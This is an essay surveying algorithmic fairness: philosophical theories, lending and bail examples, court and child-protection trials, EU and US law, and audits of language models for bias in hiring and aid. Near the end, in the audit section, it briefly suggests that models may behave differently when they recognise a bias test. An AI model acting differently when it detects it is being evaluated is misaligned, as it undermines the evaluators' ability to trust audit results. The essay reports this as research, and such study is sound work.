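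A defender of the approach could reply that a credit score used by every bank is part of the basic structure. But Rawls's principles would then apply to the score together with wages, taxes and schools, and equalising its error rates might do little for the worst off.

Zhang, in *Affirmative Algorithms*, starts instead from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, which says that people should be able to relate to one another as equals and participate fully in a democracy. Zhang argues that pretrial detention does more damage to access to the conditions for such equality in Black communities than in others. She concludes that if courts use risk scores at all, they should lower the scores for Black defendants. A court could also address this concern by setting a higher detention threshold for Black defendants, which would leave the risk estimates accurate.

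### When accurate data record past wrongs

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways injustice can affect data. If sexist managers give women worse reviews than they deserve, the data are wrong, and better data would help. But if pupils learn less because the state underfunds their school, an accurate test will record that they have fewer skills, and improving the test will not remove the effect of the injustice.

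Hellman argues that people compound a past injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. The insurer has estimated her risk correctly, but the abuse now costs Amy money as well.

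Hellman thinks this gives the insurer a moral reason not to charge Amy more, although other reasons can outweigh it. An insurer that ignored abuse when setting prices might have to charge everyone more and lose customers to competitors. She therefore suggests that the law may need to bind all insurers.

The main objection in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) is that other concerns explain the example's appeal. We have reason not to add to the burdens of people who are already badly off, whether through injustice or bad luck. The insurer also seems to accept domestic abuse as just another variable.

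To remove this second concern, Eidelson imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner fails because child abuse affected his personality, but the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. According to Eidelson, Hellman replied that she still sees a distinct wrong in such cases, and that their intuitions may simply differ.

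*Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* also argues that some of the appeal of Hellman's principle comes from a different duty, and that algorithms rarely violate some versions of the principle.

Bad luck is a difficult case for Hellman. She imagines Brett, who is seeking parole and whose father and brother are in prison. If data show that people from such families reoffend more often, should this count against him? Hellman accepts that there may be a reason not to compound misfortune, but she is more confident that there is a reason not to compound injustice.

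In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) argues that punishment should respond to how people behave when they have real options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them. This counts against raising someone's risk score because of parental neglect, domestic violence or relatives' crimes. It would protect Brett even if nobody had wronged him, and even if every group had the same error rates. But because the argument is about punishment, it does not show that lenders must ignore facts that borrowers could not control.

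### Inequality that follows race

Eidelson's alternative looks to the future. He argues that inequality does special harm when it follows race, sex or another socially important trait, for three reasons:

- Employers who expect less of a group offer it fewer opportunities. Its members then have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the expectation.
- When disadvantaged people live and socialise mostly with one another, each person's setbacks also reduce the opportunities of friends and neighbours.
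- Stigma makes the rest of society less sympathetic, so it comes to see the group's disadvantages as normal.

An algorithm can sustain a pattern of group disadvantage without misjudging anyone. Even a perfect predictor would choose fewer people from a group that has had worse opportunities. Real predictors tend to choose fewer still, because the group's future high performers often resemble past high performers less. The case for changing the pattern would be just as strong if no injustice had caused it.

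This view also applies where there is no past wrong to compound. A needless height requirement for prison guards excludes more women than men. Women's height does not result from injustice, but the rule still keeps women out of jobs that men already dominate.

One objection is that Eidelson's argument gives rejected applicants no complaint of their own. It protects them because hiring them would improve a social pattern. It does not help someone whose poverty results from a serious wrong but who belongs to no disadvantaged group. Eidelson accepts that anti-discrimination law leaves out people who are just as badly off, but says helping them would not have the same social benefit. He recognises personal wrongs such as disrespect, but treats them as a separate matter.

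### A lender with accurate scores

Suppose banks once refused mortgages to families from a minority group, whose descendants therefore inherited less wealth. A bank today ignores group membership but considers savings, and its repayment estimates are accurate for everyone.

| Chance of repaying | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,400 | 100 |
| 70% | 1,800 | 200 |
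| 50% | 1,800 | 700 |

The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. It accepts 60% of majority applicants and 10% of minority applicants.

On Hellman's view, the bank has a reason to lend to minority applicants whose low savings result from the earlier exclusion. That reason is most likely to change the bank's decision about the 200 people with a 70% chance of repaying. The bank would lose money on these loans, but the average loss per loan would be only half of what it earns from a repaid loan. Hellman accepts that her principle may matter only for people who fall just short of the usual standard.

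Eidelson's view also favours these 200 loans if they would narrow the gap in home ownership. But the two views differ about some individual applicants. A recent immigrant from the minority group whose family never suffered the exclusion has no claim under Hellman's principle, but lending to them may still narrow the gap. A majority applicant who is poor because an employer cheated them has a claim under Hellman's principle but not under Eidelson's.

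Hellman's principle seems to explain an applicant's complaint better, because it concerns what happened to that person. Eidelson's is easier for a regulator to use, since nobody can trace the causes of 10,000 people's savings. Neither requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from both groups. Eidelson points out that looser lending could lead many borrowers into default and foreclosure, leaving them worse off than if the bank had refused them.

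### Ideal patterns and delayed effects

Imposing equal lending rates on a bank would not necessarily make present society more just, even though such rates might be normal in a just society. Fazelpour and Lipton criticize much research on algorithmic fairness on these grounds. Researchers pick one feature of an ideal world, such as equality on some statistic, measure how far an algorithm departs from it, and try to close the gap. Philosophers use "ideal theory" to mean reasoning from a perfectly just world, and "non-ideal theory" to mean starting from existing injustices and working out what would reduce them.

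Fazelpour and Lipton argue that a gap in a statistic is not enough to determine what caused it, who should act, or whether closing it would help. The bank's lending gap might call for cheaper loans, help with deposits or compensation from the state, but these remedies play no part in a rule about lending rates. Loi and colleagues accept that the conditions in which their principle supports a standard criterion may be rare in the real world. But even in non-ideal theory, judging whether a change is an improvement requires some standard, so the criticism does not make theories of justice unnecessary.

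Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model how a fairness criterion can harm the group it is meant to protect. Applied to this bank, the mechanism has four steps:

1. A loan changes the borrower's credit score. Suppose repaying raises it by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150.
2. On average, a loan therefore helps only people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The expected change is +52.5 points for someone with a 90% chance, +7.5 at 70% and −37.5 at 50%.
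3. As the bank lends to more of the minority, starting with the safest applicants, the group's average score first rises and then falls. With enough loans, it ends up lower than if the bank had lent to nobody.
4. A fairness criterion ties lending in the minority to lending in the majority. The bank could equalise the rates by refusing 4,500 good majority customers, but this would cost it about four times as much as making 500 risky loans to the minority. It therefore makes the risky loans.

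The table shows the average change across all 1,000 minority applicants, including those who get no loan.

| Lending rule | Loans to the minority | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 100 | +5.3 |
| Everyone with at least a 70% chance | 300 | +6.8 |
| Equal selection rates | 600 | −4.5 |
| Loans to an equal share of those who would repay | 643 | −6.1 |

Both fairness criteria can leave the minority worse off than the most profitable rule would, but Liu, Dean and colleagues show that the same criteria can also help a group. Which criterion does better depends on how the groups' scores are distributed. The paper's model covers only one round of lending, and it counts changes in credit scores but not the value of owning a home.

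The result also depends on the scores being accurate. Liu, Dean and colleagues found that fairness criteria are more likely to help when scores underestimate a disadvantaged group. Suppose the minority applicants with an estimated 50% chance of repaying really had a 70% chance. Equal selection rates would then raise the group's average score by 9 points, more than any rule in the table. So before imposing a fairness criterion, a regulator needs to know whether past injustice has distorted the estimates or reduced people's actual chances of repaying.

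## Judging the whole decision process

Equal lending rates can lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores, because their effect depends on what happens after the bank applies them. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, goes further. He argues that asking whether an algorithm's statistics are fair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole system that makes the decision.

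### The category-error argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Whether a decision is fair depends on what happens to people.
2. What happens to people depends on the officials who use the algorithm, the procedures around it and the institution it serves, as well as on the algorithm itself.
3. The algorithm's statistics alone therefore reveal little about whether people are treated fairly.

Narayanan also argues that discrimination is too narrow a complaint. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for what they might do, based on scores that defendants could hardly challenge. An objection to that practice is non-comparative, meaning it does not depend on how other defendants are treated, so equal error rates would not resolve it.

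Attention to discrimination in hiring software can obscure whether the software predicts job performance. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check its product's predictions. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants from videos, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. An audit of a single tool cannot detect that inequality because it compares only people who had to take the test.

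Other harms come from a lack of safeguards or from political disagreement. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on faulty data and without a chance to appeal. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. In the United States, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in those neighbourhoods. Narayanan considers this unjust but thinks that voters and public debate, rather than scholars with a formula, should decide how much of the country's past injustice Amazon has to remedy.

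### Whether an algorithm can be unfair by itself

The best reply is that we can find faults in an algorithm even if only the whole decision process does harm, just as a mechanic can find bad brakes without studying traffic. In the health care study, doctors did little to correct the algorithm's bias, so testing the algorithm alone was a fairly good way to predict who would miss out on help.

Narayanan accepts part of this. He says public pressure over discrimination led to several fixes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a CV screener that was biased against women. His textbook treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that can reveal a problem in the larger system but should never be constraints to satisfy. This is close to Fleisher's view that the criteria are evidence of unfairness. It is also more modest than the phrase "category error" suggests, because a statistic that can be evidence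 about the system has some connection to what happens to people.

The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell wrote the companion chapter. In their introduction to *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli say she holds that no AI system can be wholly fair, but that making algorithms fair is still a morally important aim. The two chapters are compatible, because one can try to make an algorithm fairer while accepting that this will not make the decision fair.

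The appeal to politics is less convincing. Narayanan is right that a fairness rule without public support will meet fierce resistance, but that affects whether the rule will last, not whether it is right. A majority can support an arrangement that treats a minority unfairly, and people who want to change the majority's mind need to explain what is unfair about the arrangement.

### Designing the bureaucracy

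He proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which officials and software apply policy together. The study would cover how an agency sets its goals, weighs costs and benefits, and decides individual cases.

Goals are a problem because officials rarely state them in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by choosing between concrete policies. They may not know how much speed they would give up for accuracy until they compare two ways of running an office. Someone has to specify an algorithm's goal at the start, and it may be a programmer who picks whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan thinks this happened with organ transplants, where algorithms prioritized saving the most years of life over other moral considerations, with little public debate. He suggests that agencies build trial models, look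 at the policies they imply, and revise the goals in response.

Cost-benefit analysis could help with choices that developers usually leave to intuition, such as the threshold for detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between becoming the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who are that dangerous. For example, if a month in jail is as bad as being burgled, a court that jails ten people for a month and prevents one burglary does ten times as much harm as it prevents. Different survey questions might give different answers, but fairness criteria that only compare groups don't measure whether detention does more harm than it prevents.

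Agencies should also distinguish a person's risk from how much they would benefit from help. One student may be likely to drop out because of failing grades, and another because investors have funded the student's company. Their risk scores could be identical, but only the first would benefit much from a tutor.

For individual cases, Narayanan imagines "street-level algorithms" that could explain decisions, correct faulty records, and pass unusual cases to a person. He wrote in 2025 that these were not close to being achieved. Until they exist, he thinks fairness requires predictive tools to support human decision-makers instead of replacing them. It is therefore important to know how people use the tools' scores.

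### What Kentucky's judges did

Kentucky's courts scored defendants from 0 to 24 on twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. Judges learned only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that 90% of cases in the spring of 2011 were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of these defendants without requiring money. Defendants who cannot pay bail stay in jail. In a later case, Keith White spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500.

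In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Because the method of calculating risk stayed the same, the economist Alex Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the share of these defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk cases. Some of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had already done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation still made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common among defendants just below the high-risk threshold.

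A likely explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A recommendation lets the judge share the blame for a release with the legislature.

The recommendation was the same for everyone with the same risk level, but its effect differed by race. Albright (2024), in an earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that it raised lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, white and Black defendants with low or moderate risk levels had received lenient bail at similar rates. Under the law, Black defendants overall were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, there would still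 have been a gap of 3.3 points, because a larger share of Black defendants were high risk.

Most of the racial difference in the reform's effect came from differences among judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less, and when Albright let the effect vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The reform could therefore widen the racial gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. The racial result deserves some caution because the 2025 version of the paper no longer presents it among the main findings, but Stevenson had earlier found a similar regional pattern.

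The effect on release was much smaller. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, although following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. Some of the defendants whom judges spared from money bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges were returning to their previous habits, and more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016.

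The made-up court shows how judges' decisions can make outcomes unfair even when the tool is fair. Suppose better evidence has reduced the tool's false positive rate to 5% in both groups. Judges detain everyone the tool flags, but in group A they also detain a fifth of the people it does not flag. Group A has 500 people who would have stayed out of trouble. The tool wrongly flags 25 of them, and judges detain 95 of the other 475, so in total they detain 120, or 24%. In group B the figure is still 5%. An auditor who tests only the tool would find equal error rates and miss this difference.

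### Two randomised trials

The best evidence on whether scores help officials comes from trials that randomize whether officials see the score in each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a judge's decisions in the Dane County trial with the tool's recommendations, including those the judge did not see.

| Judge's decision compared with the tool's recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
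|---|---|---|
| Both favour release without cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favour cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised agreement with it from about 70% to 75% but did not improve accuracy. When the court and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Following it automatically would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble, so the freedom to override it protected defendants in this court.

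A trial in child protection had better results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 cases. In a randomly chosen group of them, the team could consult, or ignore, a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

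The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Grimon and Mills think the workers also judged which children an investigation would help. Narayanan wants agencies to make this distinction between risk and benefit. In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than workers who had access to it.

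The effects on fairness are less certain. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, though the changes were not statistically significant.

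In this trial, the score helped workers who knew what it left out, even though its label, foster care placement, is a decision by the same agency and may reflect the agency's past biases. This result counts against judging the tool by its label, and against the view that algorithms only distract from reform. Such successes seem uncommon so far, at least in courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

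### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to follow fairness researchers' recommendations when it built Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications city staff should investigate for errors or fraud. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw made the story public in a joint investigation, for which the city gave them access. The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, not including nationality or sex, and its designers chose a type of model whose workings they could inspect.

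Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reweighted its training data, and the disparity largely disappeared. The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding the applications that needed a closer look. The city ended the project that November.

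Narayanan's critics and supporters can both cite this case. Correcting a statistic on old data did not make the model fair to new applicants, but measuring the same kind of statistic during the pilot helped the city see that the model had failed. The pilot also compared the model with the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on, which a bias audit alone would not have done.

The city's Participation Council, which includes people who receive benefits, had opposed the model from early on. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects, and even perfectly equal error rates across groups would not have resolved that objection. The city could, for example, have spent the money on helping people fill in their forms correctly, since many wrong payments begin with an honest mistake.

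### Explanations and appeals

A person harmed by a score may want to know why, whether or not the score harms other groups equally. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases this demand on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to understand the rules that institutions apply to them, both to pursue their goals and to challenge mistakes. If a bank refuses a loan because its records list a paid debt as unpaid, the applicant cannot correct the error without knowing that the debt affected the decision.

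Renée Jorgensen makes a related demand in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022). She accepts statistical predictions about individuals, but thinks people must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid them. The COMPAS question about a parent's time in jail does not meet this requirement.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision-makers owe the people they decide about proper consideration, which involves responding to the right reasons. An official who relies on an opaque score to decide someone's parole may not know the reasons for the decision. On this view, the official could wrong a prisoner even if the prisoner never asked for an explanation, or even if the score was correct.

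It is less clear what a good explanation would contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes information about an algorithm's training data and accuracy from an explanation of which factors decided one person's case. The applicant with the paid debt needs the second kind, but even a plausible explanation is of little use if the applicant cannot act on it. Explanations can also mislead. In Nyholm and colleagues' volume, Emily Sullivan warns that requiring one for every decision could produce a "tyranny of rationalization", and David Danks argues that the explanations offered by "explainable AI" are not the kind that matter ethically.

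An appeal at least gives the explanation a purpose, but agencies often resist appeals because handling them requires staff, and saving on staff was a main reason for automating. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation but, when errors occur, point to small print requiring a human to make the final decision.

Appeals can introduce disparities of their own. In the court with false positive rates of 5% in both groups, 25 people in group A and 40 in group B are wrongly jailed. Suppose an appeal frees everyone with a good lawyer, and 20% of those wrongly jailed in group A have one, compared with 60% in group B. Then 20 people in group A and 16 in group B remain in jail, and the false positive rates become 4% and 2%. The appeals have helped people in both groups, so the remedy is to provide more good lawyers rather than allow fewer appeals.

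### A person in charge

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it came with an explanation and a right of appeal. The philosopher Linda Eggert, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that machines are not bound by moral duties and lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate what is morally at stake in an action. A judge can notice that a defendant is very young and therefore less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges sometimes override risk scores for this reason, which the designers had not considered.

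The usual reply is that human judgment is opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people demand more of algorithms than of one another. Judges give reasons, but nobody can inspect a judge's brain to check that those reasons led to the decision, and a judge may be unaware of a bias. An auditor can at least rerun an algorithm with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes.

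That reply rebuts a demand for complete transparency, but it does not fully answer Eggert, whose concern is who can respond to moral reasons rather than who is easier to inspect. A defendant can raise a consideration that no one had thought of, and the judge can be moved by it and answer for the result.

But employing a person does not guarantee this. Narayanan recounts how Viana Ferguson, a content moderator at Facebook, came across a photograph of a white family with a Black child and a caption implying that the child was a pet. She thought it plainly racist, but her manager would not remove it because no rule covered a meaning that depended on the picture and the words together. A person who must follow a script is no more receptive than software, so the officials need some discretion, though Kentucky shows the risk of giving it to them. An agency can limit that risk by auditing the officials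 as well as the tool, recording each override with a reason and comparing the results across judges and groups.

### What the law requires

American law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits both in employment, but the two rules can conflict. An employer might want to equalise selection rates by setting a different cutoff for each race on an employment test, which Title VII has expressly forbidden since 1991.

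The Trump administration has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, but the statute remains in force, so applicants can still sue. The best-known case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using it had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but the first makes it harder for vendors and employers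 to blame each other.

European law more directly addresses how people use a score. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a bank draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. Organizations therefore can't always avoid the rule by having a person nominally make the decision.

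The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for welfare. Providers will have to examine their data for bias and design systems that people can oversee and override. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

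## Language models and tasks without a known right answer

The AI Act regulates hiring, credit and welfare tools according to their use. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text, has no single use. The same model can screen CVs, draft emails, answer medical questions and write stories.

Most group fairness criteria compare decisions with outcomes. If a bank uses a language model to predict repayment, it can calculate error rates for men and women as with any other tool. But if someone asks the model for a reference letter, there is no known right letter to compare it with, so nobody can count it as a false positive or a false negative. Comparing selection rates doesn't require known outcomes, but it does require yes-or-no decisions.

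It can also be unclear whose treatment to compare. A woman who asks a model what salary to request is its user, but if a recruiter asks it to summarise her CV, she is the subject and may never see the summary. A model could serve all its users equally well and still describe some of its subjects in stereotypes. It can affect third parties too. If it explains how to roast coffee using information from websites but doesn't send users to them, the websites' owners lose visitors.

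### How much of the impossibility argument is proof

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that such difficulties make it intractable to build a general-purpose language model that is fair by the established criteria. Their argument draws on two mathematical results by other researchers, but they acknowledge that they did not develop the argument itself mathematically.

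Lechner and colleagues showed in 2021 that only a trivial model, such as a rule that selects everyone, can be fair for every population it might be applied to. Suppose fairness means selecting equal shares of men and women, and an employer shortlists all graduates and nobody else. This rule is fair in a town where half the men and half the women have degrees, but not in one where 60% of men and 40% of women do. Any rule that selects some kinds of applicant and rejects others will be unfair in some possible town.

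Dwork and Ilvento showed in 2019 that two fair programs can form an unfair system. Suppose applicants must pass two screening programs, each of which passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If the same 50 men pass both programs but only 25 women do, the employer will accept twice as many men as women. This matters for language models because developers often connect them, for example by having one model rate a summary that another wrote.

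Both results also apply to ordinary risk scores. They don't rule out fairness in a particular use, since an employer only has to consider the applicants it gets and can measure the combined effect of its two programs.

The rest of the argument concerns practical obstacles. Developers cannot simply delete race or sex from the training text, because models can infer an author's characteristics from the author's writing. Deletion can also remove information that the text needs, such as when a story explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity for every task, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model for every task. Current methods also cannot reliably remove an association for one task without damaging other tasks.

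Better methods could reduce some of these obstacles. Anthis and colleagues suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in context, and they recommend testing particular uses in the meantime. The word "impossibility" therefore seems too strong. Their argument is a good reason to distrust any certificate that a model is fair for every purpose, but not a reason to stop trying to make a model fair for a particular use.

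### Changing only the name

Many tests of particular uses of language models change only the name on an application, as audit studies of human employers do. These tests don't require a known right answer, because they only check whether the model treats otherwise identical applications the same way.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.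 GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models and also found an advantage for women and Black candidates. However, it found a penalty for disabled candidates, which a developer who checked only race and sex would have missed. Alignment training, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour, increased the advantage for women and reduced the disability penalty without eliminating it. These results support the argument in Wang's *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) that researchers should not measure and correct racism, sexism and ableism as if they were all alike.

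Other recent audits found a disadvantage for women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, depending on the model and on whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. However, the male versions differed in more than the name, using words like "decisive" where the female versions used words like "empathetic". In a smaller experiment that kept these words the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the expert.

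Opposite effects in different jobs can also cancel out in an average. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models generated 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations. The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. The wording of a job advertisement matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it stressed cultural fit.

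### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills and education. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, and gave Hispanic and Asian claimants smaller advantages. When they ranked requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than White claimants on average, and neither favoured nor penalised Black claimants. The format also matters in hiring, but in a different way. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models chose women more often when comparing a man's CV with a woman's, but came closer to parity when they judged each CV separately.

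Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. Lukk asked them to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average gap by race was $36. When the claimants' circumstances also differed, which disguised the comparison, the gap rose to $121. The models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias, or they may have split the money equally because people with identical needs should get identical amounts.

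The most recent of these comparisons, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found almost no differences between groups. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any group difference they measured. For hiring, but not for lending or triage, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants.

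Overall, a name alone seems to make little difference to current models' average decisions, and the direction of the difference varies. But the gaps may be larger under realistic conditions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

Many decisions can also change even when the average gap is small. The name changed GPT-3.5's decision in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), but most of these changes cancelled out. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), the group gaps were under half a percentage point, but rewriting a complaint in another style changed whether two GPT models awarded money, in 3.8% of comparisons for one model and 6.3% for the other.

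### Stereotypes in free text

A model can treat people unequally without deciding anything about them, for example by describing them in demeaning or stereotyped ways. Researchers call this representational harm, as distinct from allocational harm, such as losing a job or a loan. When Keita and colleagues asked models for short recommendations, the models used more words suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting assertiveness for the female versions of the CVs. Most of that difference followed wording the researchers had put into the CVs, so the models were largely repeating an existing stereotype.

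A model's descriptions of people can also influence later decisions. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. When the name on a CV changed, the facts in the summary stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mostly in the extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, these variations made its decisions less stable but did not consistently favour one group. An audit that measured only the gap between groups might therefore miss this instability.

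Removing names and pronouns does not remove every sign of gender. Bot Mutiny describes an experiment in which a classifier still identified the intended gender of generated CVs with 81% accuracy after the researchers removed direct references to it.

It is often unclear what an unbiased description would be. If someone asks for pictures of chief executives, a model could show equal numbers of men and women, which misrepresents who holds these jobs now, or match the current proportions, which may reinforce the impression that the jobs belong to men. Other requests have a factually correct answer. In 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, apparently because it applied a preference for diversity even where this made the pictures historically false.

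### Noticing differences that matter

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) designed a test for mistakes of this kind. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, they point out that 32 of 37 earlier bias benchmarks reward models for ignoring group differences. Their test consists of eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

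One question is whether a shop that bans headwear for staff may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab, and which of the two it may refuse. The right answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. Another question is which candidates a synagogue may limit its search to when hiring an executive director.

Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

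difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + needless ones)

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that correctly distinguishes between groups in all 1,000 questions that call for it, but also distinguishes between them in the other 1,000, scores 1 on difference awareness and only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

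GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b were the fairest of ten models on older tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made their difference awareness worse. After that instruction, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was.

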